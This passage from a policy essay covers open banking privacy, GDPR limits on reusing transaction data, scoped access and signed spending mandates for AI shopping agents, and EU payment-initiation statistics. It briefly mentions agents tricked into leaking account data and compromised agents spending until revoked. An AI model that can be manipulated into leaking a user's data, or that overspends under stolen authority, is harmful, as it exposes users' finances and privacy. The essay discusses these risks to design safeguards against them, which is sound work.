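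The researchers measured how many people were unique in the data, but they didn't put names to them. Uniqueness may not be enough to identify someone, because Ruth might be the only person in the data with those four purchases while someone outside it made the same four. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), which examines this problem for internet search records, reports that the European Commission doesn't count isolating someone's records as re-identification unless somebody can also reliably link them to a particular person. It also notes that uniqueness is stronger evidence of identity when a data set covers the whole population. The objection is therefore weaker for a company with nearly everyone's transactions than for one with a small sample.

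A second objection is that removing names is a very poor way to anonymise data. *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018) argues that established methods do much better. One method groups people with similar records and gives everyone in a group the same averaged values, so that nobody stands out. That could work for a researcher studying how much a town spends on food, but not for Ruth's budgeting app, which needs her actual purchases.

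Other work suggests that a unicity figure can also understate the danger. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026) points out, in a study of students' online learning records, that the figure is an average and so hides the people who are easiest to find. Private information can also be revealed about someone who isn't unique in the data. *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk in Anonymized Datasets* (2025) gives the example of a table in which each person shares the same traits with at least two others. If everyone in their twenties in that table has a cold, anyone who knows that Ruth is 27 and in the table learns that she has a cold.

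The 90% figure is therefore best read as a warning about data with only the names removed. A seller can't guarantee that such data is anonymous, at least when the buyer already knows a few of Ruth's purchases, and a supermarket with a loyalty scheme knows dozens.

### What European law lets a company do with the data

PSD2 allows an AISP to use account data only for the service the customer explicitly requested. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sometimes also lets a company reuse data for a new, compatible purpose. Guidelines 06/2020 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explain how the two laws apply together.

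The EDPB concluded that an account service needs Ruth's consent under the GDPR to use her data for a new purpose, unless a specific law requires or permits the use. The service can't rely on the new purpose being compatible with the original one. An app that sorts her spending, for example, can't sell her data to a market researcher on the grounds that both activities involve statistics. It can ask for her consent, but she should generally be able to refuse and keep using the app.

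Daniel is what the EDPB calls a "silent party", someone whose data a company handles because of its contract with somebody else. The app may process his rent payments because it has a legitimate interest in serving Ruth, but only in ways he could reasonably expect. It may not build a profile of him for another purpose. It also can't ask him for permission to do so, because it would have to use his data to find him, and the EDPB saw no legal basis for that.

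The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals health, religion, political opinions or trade union membership. The EDPB thought a company handling people's transactions would very likely come across such data. The company then normally needs explicit consent. Ruth can give it for herself but not for Daniel, whose payment reference might mention his church. If no exception applies, the company has to keep the data out by technical means, such as the filters the EDPB suggested.

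Filters are harder to build than the guidance implies. Software usually has to read a payment's description to tell whether the payment is sensitive, and by then it has processed the data. The bank could filter the data first, but some banks have used security as a reason to hinder competitors. Leaving out a whole field is cruder but more reliable, and the UK's API already allows this with its basic version of transactions.

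The United States has tried a similar approach. The contested federal rule on personal financial data would let a company collect and keep only what it reasonably needs for the product the customer asked for. Selling the data or using it for targeted advertising would not count as part of that product, and the customer would have to renew permission every year.

### Why a refund doesn't repair lost privacy

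A leaked statement has no exact amount to refund, as an unauthorised payment does. In the Plaid case, one user objected that he would get the same payment as people who had linked only one account, though he had linked several. The court rejected his objection, partly because more accounts don't necessarily mean more data. That was sensible, since nobody could have worked out what each person's exposure was worth. But equal payments meant that a user whose history included a payment to an abortion clinic would receive the same $31.50 as one who had only bought groceries.

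Insurers also find leaks harder to price than unauthorised payments, which are numerous and each have a known cost. Leaks are rarer, affect all of a company's customers at once, and often leave no specific sum to reimburse. The EBA's formula required the established AISP in the earlier example to hold cover worth 48 cents per client, which looks roughly adequate next to Plaid's settlement of 59 cents per person. But the settlement is a poor measure of the harm users suffered, because it reflects what they could hope to win in court, where most of the claims about lost money had already failed.

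Unlike the American laws in the Plaid case, the GDPR allows compensation for distress without any financial loss, though Ruth would still have to show that she suffered distress. Fines suit this kind of harm better than compensation, because a regulator can impose one without working out what each customer lost, and the threat of a fine may deter a company from collecting the data. For the same reason, Plaid's promise to delete data and store less of it is the most valuable part of the settlement.

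### What customers gain from sharing

The main reply is that customers would also lose benefits if viewing were strictly limited. Carlin, Olafsson and Pagel, in *Mobile Apps and Financial Decision Making* (2023), studied an app that gathers its users' financial accounts in one place, and found that easier access to this information was followed by lower bank fees. Babina and colleagues, in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (2025), found that open banking in the UK helped consumers get financial advice and credit, and helped small businesses find new lenders. For example, a person with no credit history can use her bank statements to show that she pays her rent on time.

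In Babina and colleagues' economic model, sharing data for advice benefits everyone, but sharing it for credit can raise prices for people who are expensive to lend to or who value their privacy. People who value their privacy pay more because a lender may suspect that anyone who refuses to share has something to hide. Requiring Ruth's consent protects her less if refusing makes her loan more expensive.

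Still, most of these benefits don't require the broad access that the Plaid users complained about. An app that only has to confirm that Ruth owns an account doesn't need years of her transactions. A lender may need six months of income and regular bills, but not the name of her clinic. Narrower permissions would keep nearly all of the benefit in both cases, and a bank can enforce them, unlike a company's promise about how it will use the data later. Budgeting is harder, because an app that sorts all of Ruth's spending needs to see all of it. She then has to rely on limits on how the company reuses her data, and on someone checking that it follows them.

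The privacy case is therefore strongest against broad and indefinite permissions. It doesn't justify requiring a company to hold €50,000 in capital before it may view an account, since capital does little to prevent a leak.

### What an AI agent should be allowed to read

A budgeting app has a fixed purpose, but a general AI agent may use what it reads for whatever its user asks next. Permission to "read the account" is too vague for such an agent.

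Suppose she asks the agent to find subscriptions she has forgotten about. It needs the date, amount and payee of regular payments to businesses, but not her balance, salary or saved payees. If it can't see transfers to and from individuals, it won't see any that involve Daniel. Thirteen months of history would catch annual renewals. The agent needs to read the data only once, so its token can expire the same day.

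The purpose is harder to enforce. If an agent reads about the fertility clinic on Monday, the bank can't stop it from using that information on Friday, when Ruth asks for help choosing health insurance. A designer can reduce the risk by giving each task its own token and deleting the data when the task ends. The deletion must also cover the agent's notes and logs, because an agent with long-term memory might have written down that Ruth is trying to have a child, and that note would remain after the token expired.

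Ruth also needs to know where the data may go. An agent often sends what it reads to a model on its developer's computers, and it may pass some of it to a search engine, a shop or another agent. Each recipient can keep a copy. The permission should name them and rule out advertising, resale and training new models unless she agrees to those separately. (An agent can also leak data because someone has tricked it, which a list of permitted recipients prevents only if something other than the agent enforces it.)

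An agent can do some tasks without seeing any transactions. If Ruth wants to know whether she can afford a £400 washing machine this month, her bank could answer yes or no, as it does for a card issuer, and the agent would have no transaction history to pass on.

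## The case for giving AI agents standing authority within limits

An agent that can check whether Ruth can afford a £400 washing machine could also buy it for her. On Monday she picks a model and asks the agent to order it once any shop sells it for less than £400. At three on Thursday morning, a shop with two left cuts the price to £370. The agent fills in the order and Ruth's bank sends an approval request to her phone, but she doesn't see it until she wakes at seven, after both machines have sold.

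Ruth had already chosen the machine and the price. A second approval on Thursday would have let her check the shop and the exact amount, but she lost the purchase because it was required. The problem is worse for larger tasks. An agent that spends two weeks organising her house move might pay a van company, a cleaner and a locksmith. If each payment needs her fingerprint at an unpredictable hour, she has to stay near her phone, which is much of the work she wanted to hand over. On this view, she should be able to approve a set of limits once and have banks and shops enforce them.

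### What the Mills Review recommends

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, who was about to leave the regulator, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, describes five roles a person can have as an AI system does more of the work:

| Human's role | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | It explains an account's features |
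| Collaborator | Both plan and act together | They compare savings accounts |
| Consultant | AI leads and the person gives guidance | It plans a switch and asks for preferences |
| Approver | AI prepares actions and the person authorises the important ones | It prepares a transfer for approval |
| Observer | AI acts within limits and the person monitors it | It carries out transfers and logs them |

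The last label, "observer", refers to Ruth, who watches while the agent moves her money. It is easy to misread as describing an agent with read-only access, which can only observe her account.

Mills argues that open banking can't yet support that last role, because its consent model needs a human to click "approve". Consent is already revocable and limited in time and scope, but he thinks it can't accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks. To support such an agent, a bank would have to check whether a payment falls within authority that Ruth gave earlier and hasn't withdrawn, rather than whether she approved that particular payment. It would have to do this in real time, without authenticating her again.

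Mills's fifth priority recommendation is that the FCA consider leading work on a framework for giving agents such authority. An agent would need valid instructions, a link to an identified person, and a mandate whose scope, limits and revocation a bank can verify. The UK currently has no register of companies that operate agents, so a bank can't distinguish a real agent from an impersonator. Mills prefers to develop the standards as part of open finance, the planned extension of open banking to products such as savings, investments and insurance. He concedes that open finance may mature more slowly than AI. The FCA's board and executives will decide whether to act on his recommendations.

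Mills cites data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as evidence that agents can work alone for longer. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a person. The tasks that leading models could complete with about a 50% success rate grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This supports the claim that constant approvals will become a bigger nuisance. But that success rate would be far too low for purchases, so the same figures are also a reason for tight limits.

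Demand is harder to judge. In the review's consumer research, one in five UK adults was open to letting AI make decisions for them, a large number of people but still a minority. Mills is more cautious about the regulator's own use of AI. He recommends that FCA supervisors act as consultants and approvers when they use it, rather than as observers.

### Variable recurring payments

UK open banking already lets customers approve a series of payments in advance. With a variable recurring payment (VRP), Ruth approves a standing mandate at her bank, which authenticates her when she sets it up. The mandate specifies who may collect money, the most they may take in one payment and in each period, and when the permission ends. Within those limits, the business can collect without her authenticating again, according to Salt Edge (2026), which sells the service. A direct debit also lets a company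 collect varying amounts, but Ruth doesn't cap them.

The mandate remains valid after the first payment, unlike consent to a single payment. Ruth can withdraw the mandate through the payment company or at her bank.

Suppose she lets her energy company collect up to £150 at a time and £200 per calendar month until 30 June. The bank would treat these orders as follows:

| Date | Order | Result | Reason |
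|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | £110 to the energy company | Passes | January's total is £110 |
| 19 January | £95 to the energy company | Fails | January's total would be £205 |
| 20 January | £90 to the energy company | Passes | January's total is exactly £200 |
| 3 February | £160 to the energy company | Fails | It exceeds £150 |
| 4 February | £40 to a broadband company | Fails | The mandate doesn't name this company |
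| 10 February | £140 to the energy company | Passes | February's total is £140 |
| 2 March | £60 to the energy company | Fails | Ruth withdrew the mandate on 1 March |

The bank can make all of these decisions with simple arithmetic and a list, but it doesn't know whether Ruth used £90 worth of gas in January or the company read the wrong meter.

Variable recurring payments (VRPs) were first used for sweeping, which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. By December 2025 they made up 16% of UK open banking payments, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Open banking update* (2025). Most of that was probably sweeping, since the main scheme for paying businesses hadn't started. That scheme comes from the UK Payments Initiative (UKPI), which 31 firms set up in 2025. The FCA's *Commercial variable recurring payments* (2025) gave early 2026 as the expected date for the scheme's first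 live payments. It launched on 2 June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative UK banks and fintechs launch new payment scheme* (2026).

The first phase covers utilities, financial services and payments to local and central government. *Commercial VRP & UKPI*, a guide from a company in the industry, gives a launch target of about 75% of UK current accounts and an expected start for general online shopping in the second half of 2026. The FCA wants other schemes to compete with this one and, if legislation gives it the powers, plans to consult on long-term rules by the end of the year (FCA's *Open banking takes next step forward with launch of UK Payments Initiative*). Commercial VRPs are in use, but six months is too short to show how often customers will dispute them.

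Sweeping is an easy place for an AI agent to start. Ruth could let an agent move up to £200 a month into her savings at another bank, and if it misjudged the amount, the money would still be hers. A commercial mandate suits a company she pays regularly, but not buying the washing machine. On Monday, neither Ruth nor the agent knows which shop will cut its price, so she would need a separate mandate for every shop that might.

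### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers purchases for which the shop, price or date is not yet decided. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. At the time of the donation, Google also released version 0.2, which added payments that an agent makes while the customer is away.

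An AP2 mandate is a cryptographically signed digital document. Anyone with the right public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each starts "open", meaning it contains limits, and becomes "closed" when the agent fills in one particular purchase.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for buying a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. With Ruth as the buyer, the purchase goes as follows.

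Ruth tells her agent to buy the sneakers when they go on sale. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair of that exact product from one shop, and an open payment mandate for up to $200 to the same shop. A screen called the trusted surface shows her both drafts. It has to run on ordinary code without a language model, so the agent can't improvise what she sees. She approves with, for example, her fingerprint, and the trusted surface has the mandates signed. They contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.

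Ruth can now go to bed. When the sneakers appear at $199, the shop sends the agent a signed record of the basket and the price. The agent closes both mandates by adding these details and signs them with its own key. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as Ruth's digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures, compares $199 with the $200 limit, and releases a payment token. The agent passes the token to the shop along with the checkout mandates. The shop confirms that these are the sneakers Ruth allowed, and its payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this basket. The agent then gets signed receipts.

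The credential provider would refuse a $201 payment, and the shop would refuse if the basket contained a different pair. A company that doesn't understand one of the limits must treat that limit as not met. A shop that isn't sure what Ruth wanted can also ask her to come back and approve the purchase herself.

Other limits cover repeated purchases. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a budget as a ceiling on the total the agent spends under one mandate. With a budget of $500 and a maximum of $200 per purchase, the agent could spend $180 and then $190. A third purchase of $150 would fail because the total would reach $520, but one of $130 would pass. A mandate can also list several shops, restrict the dates, and name the PISPs that may start the payment.

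AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code for every check, so a confused agent can't exceed these limits any more than it could exceed a bank's. There is a privacy benefit too. The shop receives the checkout mandate but not the payment mandate, so it needn't find out that Ruth would have paid another dollar. (It will if it processes its own payments.)

One weakness is who can provide the screen on which Ruth approves the mandate. In open banking, the bank provides it. AP2 allows a bank or wallet to do so, but it also allows the agent's developer to provide the screen and hold the signing key. The shop then has to trust the developer's claim that Ruth saw and approved the limits.

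The documentation also leaves unclear whether its sample budget of "1000.00" is in dollars or cents, since it lists a price of $199 as 19900 cents. Two companies that read the budget differently would disagree about Ruth's limit by a factor of 100.

Card networks control agents mainly through tokens, which stand in for the card number and let the network restrict where and how an agent uses it. A credential provider may get a restricted token by showing the network Ruth's payment mandate. The mandate records what Ruth agreed to buy, and the token shows that the network allowed the payment. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system also records what a buyer agreed to, and the FIDO Alliance (2026) is using it and AP2 as starting points for common standards. Those standards would help because, as Mills points out, the systems now competing to verify agents don't work with one another, and each has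 its own rules for cancelling an agent's authority.

### An agent's purchase under EU law

If Ruth were buying her washing machine in the EU, Thursday's payment of €370 would need a new check unless an exemption applied. Her fingerprint on Monday approved a maximum price, but dynamic linking normally requires an exact amount and payee.

The PSR lifts SCA for merchant-initiated transactions, which are payments that a business triggers under an earlier agreement, such as a monthly charge for a streaming service. A developer might hope that the agent's purchase of the machine qualifies, since Ruth is asleep when it happens.

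According to Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, a purchase that a customer tells an agent to make is not a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), because the customer triggers the payment. Berryman finds that the purchase also fails the rest of the definition in Article 3(67), which requires the payer to give the mandate to the payee under an agreement between them. Here, the customer gives it to the agent. Article 91(2) lifts strong customer authentication (SCA) only for payments initiated by the payee "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

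Ruth had no involvement on Thursday, which is the developer's best answer, but that doesn't make her purchase a payment initiated by the payee. Lack of payer involvement is only an extra condition for such payments. The agreed text of PSD3 also supports Berryman. Recital 13a, in Council of the EU's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026), divides payments into those initiated by the payer "or on his/her behalf" and those initiated by the payee. An agent that orders a washing machine for Ruth is plainly acting on her behalf. A recital only explains the law, and this one is in the directive, not the regulation, so it doesn't settle the matter. Still, it would be odd for two laws negotiated together to draw this line in different places.

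Berryman sees one way to use the merchant-initiated route, which is for Ruth to give the shop itself a standing mandate. She would need to complete SCA if she set up the mandate remotely with her payment company involved. This would work for a coffee company that sends her a bag every month and charges her for it. It is less certain to work for a grocer if Ruth's agent chooses the groceries and places each order, because the agent would again be triggering the payment for her.

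Without such a mandate, the agent needs either Ruth's approval or an exemption for low-risk payments, which her bank may decline to apply. Zammit and Savona note that the PSR clarifies when a merchant or another outside company may apply SCA instead of her bank, but that company would still have to authenticate Ruth.

EU law therefore leaves little room for agents that choose a seller and pay while the user is absent. Allowing them would probably require legislators to create a new exception, because reinterpreting the existing one is unlikely to work. The UK could move faster under the FCA's planned authentication rules.

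### The wrong purchase within the right limit

A spending limit caps Ruth's loss, but it doesn't ensure that the purchase is a good one. Suppose she had told the agent only to buy "a good washing machine" for less than £400. A £370 payment would pass every check even if the machine was 60 centimetres deep and the gap in her kitchen was only 55.

AP2's product list prevents this if Ruth can name the exact model, but by then she has already done the research and the agent is only watching prices. A shop or bank can check less when she leaves more of the choice to the agent.

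A signed mandate could even weaken Ruth's position in a dispute. AP2's records are meant partly to prove what the customer approved. If Ruth approved any washing machine under £400, they would show that the purchase was within her instructions. That wouldn't help Ruth, though it would help an honest shop, which shouldn't have to pay for her agent's mistake.

Defenders of standing authority can fairly reply that people also buy washing machines that don't fit. In the UK, a shopper can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery and send the machine back. Agents could therefore have more freedom to buy returnable goods than concert tickets. Mills similarly expects more automation in retail finance for routine tasks that are easy to reverse.

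### Mandates that nobody reads

People who tap "approve" on ten payments without reading them may not read a mandate either. A mandate's page of shops, dates, ceilings and product codes is also harder to understand than "£370 to an appliance shop". And one careless tap on a mandate authorises the whole budget instead of one payment.

If the agent drafts the mandate, its developer has a reason to let it ask for too high a limit. An agent with a £1,000 limit will have fewer payments refused than one with a £400 limit, so it is more likely to finish its tasks.

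One decision may get more attention than ten interruptions, especially if Ruth makes it when she sets the task and still remembers what she wants. AP2 also requires the agent to tell her how it has interpreted her purchase request. Both points are plausible, but somebody should test them by giving people mandates that contain a mistake and counting how many notice. A good approval screen would start with the worst case in one sentence, such as "This agent can spend up to £400 by Sunday without asking you again." Ruth's bank or wallet provider should show this screen, because either has less to gain from a generous limit than the agent's developer does.

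### Authority that lasts too long

If Ruth loses her job on Wednesday and forgets about the washing machine, the agent will still buy it on Thursday, as she asked. She no longer wants to spend the money, even though nobody has stolen anything or broken a limit. Treasury News Network says more generally that consent becomes much harder to establish when an agent pays days after receiving its mandate.

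Expiry dates help, and AP2 recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish its task. The sample mandate for the sneakers lasts one hour. Ruth's would have to last several days, because the agent couldn't use a mandate that expired on Monday evening to buy in a sale on Thursday. For long tasks, the agent could also notify her before it pays and give her time to cancel. That would work for a hotel booking with free cancellation, but not for the last washing machine in a sale, which someone else could buy while the agent waited.

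Theft is a more urgent reason to withdraw authority. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol* criticises AP2 for having no way to revoke an agent's authority while it is running, so that a compromised agent keeps acting until somebody notices. BIAN, a banking standards body, is promoting its own protocol, and the paper describes mandates from AP2's first version. But the criticism is still reasonable for version 0.2, whose verification rules cover signatures and limits but don't include a step for checking whether Ruth has withdrawn her authority. The documentation leaves it mainly to the shopping agent to offer a way of managing active mandates, so if a thief controlled that agent, Ruth's request to cancel would go to the thief.

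Ruth could ask her card company to block the card, but that would stop her other card payments as well as the agent's. Variable recurring payments (VRPs) handle this better because the bank holds the mandate. Once Ruth cancels it there, the bank rejects the next payment order, whatever the payment company or the agent does.

Even a bank can't act before Ruth notices a theft, so the limits have to contain the loss until then. If she caps an agent's spending at £200 per calendar month, a thief who takes control of it on 31 January can spend £200 that day and another £200 on 1 February. A budget of £200 for the whole task would prevent the second £200 from being spent, because it doesn't reset each month.

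## Did separate rules hold back payment initiation in Europe?

A mandate for an AI agent is only useful if shops accept the payments it covers. In the EU, payment initiation could be used for those payments, but it is still a minor way to pay, and the law may be part of the reason. A PISP needs authorisation and capital that an AISP doesn't, and its customers normally have to pass SCA for every payment. If those rules discouraged companies or customers, similar rules for agents might too.

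If separate rules held back payment initiation, account access should have done much better, because its rules were lighter. That is hard to check because the EU has no official statistics on the use of either service. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023), which includes an evaluation of PSD2, relies on market researchers' estimates instead. One estimate is that open banking had 18.8 million users in 2021, but it covers all of Europe and doesn't separate the two services.

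### Has paying fallen behind viewing?

In September 2019, 124 non-bank companies provided one or both services in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). By the end of 2022 there were 353, of which 130 only viewed accounts, 202 offered both services, and the remaining 21 presumably only started payments. So 63% of the companies had the heavier approval needed to start payments, although some may rarely have used it.

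Figures from Germany's central bank show that account access grew somewhat faster than payment initiation between 2023 and 2025. According to Deutsche Bundesbank's *Statistics on payments and securities trading* (2026), AISPs accessed 11.1 million payment accounts in the first half of 2023 and 15.3 million in the second half of 2025, while the payments that PISPs started from accounts in Germany rose from 67.1 million to 86.8 million per half-year. In 2025, the number of accounts accessed hardly changed, and PISPs started 168 million payments, the same as in 2024.

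In the same statistics, payments from accounts in Germany, including those that foreign PISPs started, fell only slightly, from 85 million in the second half of 2024 to 81.6 million in the next half-year. Payments started by PISPs based in Germany fell much more, from 99.5 million to 42.9 million. Since customers mostly kept paying this way, a large provider may have moved its business to a licence in another country or changed how it reported payments.

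The UK publishes more data. Joachim's *Open banking in 2025* reports 351 million open banking payments that year, 57% more than in 2024, and 16.5 million "user connections" at the end of the year. The figures cover only 20 brands belonging to the nine largest banking groups. A customer who uses open banking with two brands counts as two connections.

| Measure | Viewing | Paying |
|---|---|---|
| Non-bank companies in the EEA, end of 2022 | 332 | 223 |
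| Accounts viewed or payments started in Germany, growth from early 2023 to late 2025 | 38% | 29% |
| The same, growth in 2025 | about 0% | about 0% |
| User connections in the UK, growth in 2025 | 35% | 36% |
| Requests to UK banks, growth in 2025 | 24% | 53% |

Viewing looks far bigger when measured by requests to banks, making up about four in five in the UK in 2025. The *Quarterly Statistics Report* (2026) from APS Bank, a small Maltese bank, lists 179,335 viewing requests and 11,241 payment requests for 1 October 2025. But a budgeting app can send requests all day without its customer doing anything, while a PISP sends them only when somebody wants to pay. Each payment also takes several requests. If the remaining fifth of UK requests all concerned payments, each completed payment took about 14 requests.

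So payment initiation hasn't clearly fallen behind read-only access, and in the UK it is growing at least as fast. But it is small compared with other ways to pay. PISPs started 2.4% of electronic credit transfers in Germany in late 2025. In the UK, they started 8% of payments on Faster Payments, the main system for quick bank transfers, in March 2025, according to Open Banking Limited, the body behind the UK standard. The UK banks carried 36 million open banking payments in January 2026 (Open Banking Limited's *New analysis reveals £43bn annual open banking opportunity for the UK economy* (2026)), but they were already handling 2.1 billion card payments a month in 2022.

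### What a licence costs

The evaluation of PSD2 relied heavily on a study by the consultancy VVA and the think tank CEPS. The researchers held 232 main interviews, received 65 survey responses, and estimated what PSD2 had cost outside companies:

| Cost to AISPs and PISPs | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Registering new companies | €10 million, once |
| Supervision fees for new companies | €3 million a year |
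| Building products that use banks' interfaces | €140 million to €285 million, once |
| Maintaining those products | €53 million a year |
| Introducing SCA | €284 million, once |

The study counted 189 of these companies in the EU, using a narrower definition than the figures above, and 151 of them had registered since 2018. Registration therefore cost a new company about €66,000 on average, while building its products cost between €0.7 million and €1.5 million. Even with the €50,000 in capital that a PISP needs, the licence would be a fairly small part of the total cost.

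The estimated cost of registration is probably too low, though. The researchers collected official fees from websites and used an average for countries where they found none. Fees don't include insurance or the salaries a company pays while it waits for approval, and companies complained that the wait varied widely between countries.

A more serious gap is that the study could only add up costs for companies that had registered, so it leaves out anyone who gave up on starting a PISP because of the licence. Research on the newcomers has the same gap. In *Lessons from the recent wave of payment institutions*, Bär and Mortimer-Schutts examined where newly authorised companies came from, who invested in them and what they did, and judged that the market was still in an early phase of experimentation. Because their sample included only companies that had been authorised, it can't show how many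 others the rules deterred.

The UK offers some indirect evidence because it kept PSD2's licence conditions. Between 2022 and early 2025, 33 companies with a live service left the market and 23 joined, yet payments were growing by around 70% a year. That growth therefore didn't come from an easier licence or a rush of new companies.

### A check at every payment

A shopper who has to find her phone and approve a payment may give up. Merchants told the European Commission that they were losing sales because of strong customer authentication (SCA), and the VVA and CEPS study put the value of failed transactions at up to €33.5 billion. The Commission points out that this figure overstates shops' losses, because they lose only the profit on a failed sale, and many customers will have paid another way or bought the item elsewhere.

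Strong customer authentication (SCA) also disrupted card payments. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to PSD2 Questionnaire Interview* (2022) cites card scheme data from the first half of 2021, soon after enforcement began for online card payments. About 22% of card payments in browsers and 53% of those in apps failed when the card issuer asked for an extra check. The association wanted looser rules, so it had a reason to choose striking figures, but they suggest that SCA burdened card payments as well as payment initiation service providers (PISPs).

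Two rules do put PISPs at a disadvantage. Card companies are allowed to skip the check at a much higher fraud rate than banks are for credit transfers. PISPs also have to give customers information about their business before each payment, and a trade body for outside companies complained that card processors have no such duty. Either rule could put off a customer in a hurry, but legislators could change these details without giving up separate licences.

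### Two accounts of the faulty interfaces

Outside companies mostly blame the banks. In consultations they described interfaces that returned error messages, left out data, or put customers through more steps than the bank's own app did. Banks could be slow to fix faults, and regulators rarely punished them. According to the VVA and CEPS study, outside companies spent about €35 million dealing with access problems. The EBA also found enforcement weak, partly because national authorities lacked the time and technical skills to inspect banks' software. The law also left many points open to dispute. According to EBA (2022), the authority had issued eight opinions on PSD2 and answered more than 200 questions about it by June 2022.

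The banks reply that PSD2 made them build interfaces for their competitors and then give them access for free. The study estimated the one-off cost at €2.2 billion, assuming 40,400 days of work for each banking group and 1,180 for each smaller bank. Those figures are weak because they rest on very few answers, mostly from banks, which want permission to charge for access. Individual banks and associations reported costs from €3 million to more than €100 million, and some couldn't separate this work from their other IT spending. The banks' point about incentives doesn't depend on the exact cost, because a bank that earns nothing from an interface has little reason to make it better than the law requires.

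The UK's competition authority instead ordered the nine largest banks to set up one organisation and use one standard. Most companies that work in both markets told the European Commission that the UK approach caused fewer problems. The authority had expected it to cost £20 million, but the bill had passed £150 million by October 2021.

A common standard didn't make payments popular straight away. The Payments Association's *Future Payments Regulation Report* (2020) reported little sign of customers using payment initiation, even in the UK. In June 2022, the number of open banking payments was still only about 0.3% of the number of card payments. By January 2026, monthly open banking payments had grown about sixfold, but banks' interfaces were hardly more reliable. They failed to complete 0.68% of requests in September 2022 and, according to Payment Expert (2025), 0.61% in October 2025.

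Even a low failure rate can matter when one payment needs many requests. With 14 requests and a failure rate of 0.61%, about 8% of payments would have at least one failed request, if failures were independent. Far fewer payments would be lost, because software can often retry. The overall rate also doesn't count customers who gave up because the steps were confusing.

Germany and the UK are worth comparing because their licence rules are nearly the same. PISPs started about 168 million payments from accounts in Germany in both 2024 and 2025, while the UK total rose from about 224 million to 351 million. The European Commission warns against reading too much into such comparisons, since the UK had far fewer banks and supervisors to coordinate. The warning is fair, but this difference also supports the outside companies' view that coordination matters.

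Faulty interfaces alone can't explain a gap between payment initiation and account access, because AISPs use the same interfaces. But a fault probably harms payments more. A budgeting app can fetch yesterday's transactions an hour late, while a shopper at the checkout will pay by card instead.

### Recurring payments, refunds and speed

PSD2 doesn't oblige banks to let PISPs collect varying amounts under a standing mandate. A voluntary European scheme called SPAA includes this as an optional extra that banks can charge for, according to the consultancy Connective Payments. Without this ability, PISPs can't easily compete with direct debit for energy bills or subscriptions. That market is large. Germans made 5.1 billion direct debits in the second half of 2025, almost 60 times the number of payments PISPs initiated.

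UK customers have been able to use variable recurring payments to move money between their own accounts, and these payments nearly doubled in 2025. But single payments also grew by 52%. If those were the only two kinds, recurring payments accounted for about a fifth of the year's growth. Lacking variable recurring payments is therefore a handicap for PISPs in the EU, but UK payment initiation would have grown quickly without them.

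Whether the lack of card-style refunds held back payment initiation is harder to test. Shoppers have a good reason to prefer cards if they can reverse the payment when a parcel doesn't arrive. But Dutch shoppers mostly pay online by bank transfer, which also lacks a card network's dispute process. People may care less about a protection they never got used to having.

Slow transfers might also have put shops off, since an ordinary transfer can take a day. Germany provides a rough test, because instant transfers there more than doubled, from 186 million in the second half of 2024 to 394 million a year later. Payments through PISPs rose by only 2%. Faster transfers alone haven't yet led to many more PISP payments, though shops may need more time to adapt.

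### Cards, and schemes that banks run themselves

Most people already have a way to pay that works. Cards made up 57% of the euro area's non-cash payments in the second half of 2025, according to Banque de France's *Payments statistics*, and there are 2.5 cards for every inhabitant (European Central Bank (2026)). In a 2022 study for the European Central Bank, the research company Kantar found that people felt well served and many were trying to use fewer payment methods.

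Pay-by-bank mainly saves the shop money, and PSD2 made it harder for shops to share that saving with customers. The directive banned surcharges on most consumer cards, so Ruth pays €60 for her shoes whether she uses a card or pays by bank. The ban protects her from unexpected charges at the checkout, but it also removes the simplest reason to try pay-by-bank, which is a lower price.

The European Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board criticised its impact assessment for being unclear about whether consumers wanted open banking at all. Bank-run schemes show that many people do want to pay from their accounts. iDEAL in the Netherlands, Bizum in Spain, Blik in Poland and Swish in Sweden all let customers of the major local banks do this. Three of them grew quickly around the time PSD2 took effect:

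| Scheme | Earlier value of payments | Value in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| iDEAL | €33 billion (2017) | €99 billion |
| Bizum | €1 billion (2018) | €26 billion |
| Blik | €1 billion (2017) | €23 billion |

By 2022, account-to-account schemes had a 75% share of consumers' online payments to businesses in the Netherlands and 53% in Poland. These schemes' customers also have to authenticate themselves under PSD2, and they have cards that work well. So neither SCA nor the popularity of cards makes it impossible to get people to pay from their accounts.

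These schemes have advantages that a new PISP lacks. The banks behind them want them to succeed, they appear in apps that customers already trust, and one familiar button works with all the main banks. Banks are also already authorised, so they don't need a separate PISP licence. iDEAL is therefore a poor test of the licence's effect, because it differs from a new PISP in several other ways too.

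The schemes also take customers that PISPs might have won. Poland had 30 outside companies at the end of 2022, more than any EU country except Sweden and Germany, but a Polish shop that already offers Blik has less reason to add another way of paying by bank. In Germany, the average payment through a PISP was €577 in late 2025, compared with €70 for a remote card payment. A few very large payments may have raised the PISP average, but the gap suggests that PISPs do much of their business outside ordinary online shopping.

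### Sofort before the licence, and Pix in Brazil

Sofort initiated payments without a special licence, but after ten years in business it had only a small share of German online sales. Banks were warning customers against it, so its share doesn't show how large an unlicensed service could have become with their cooperation. Still, operating without a licence wasn't enough to make Sofort a serious rival to cards or PayPal.

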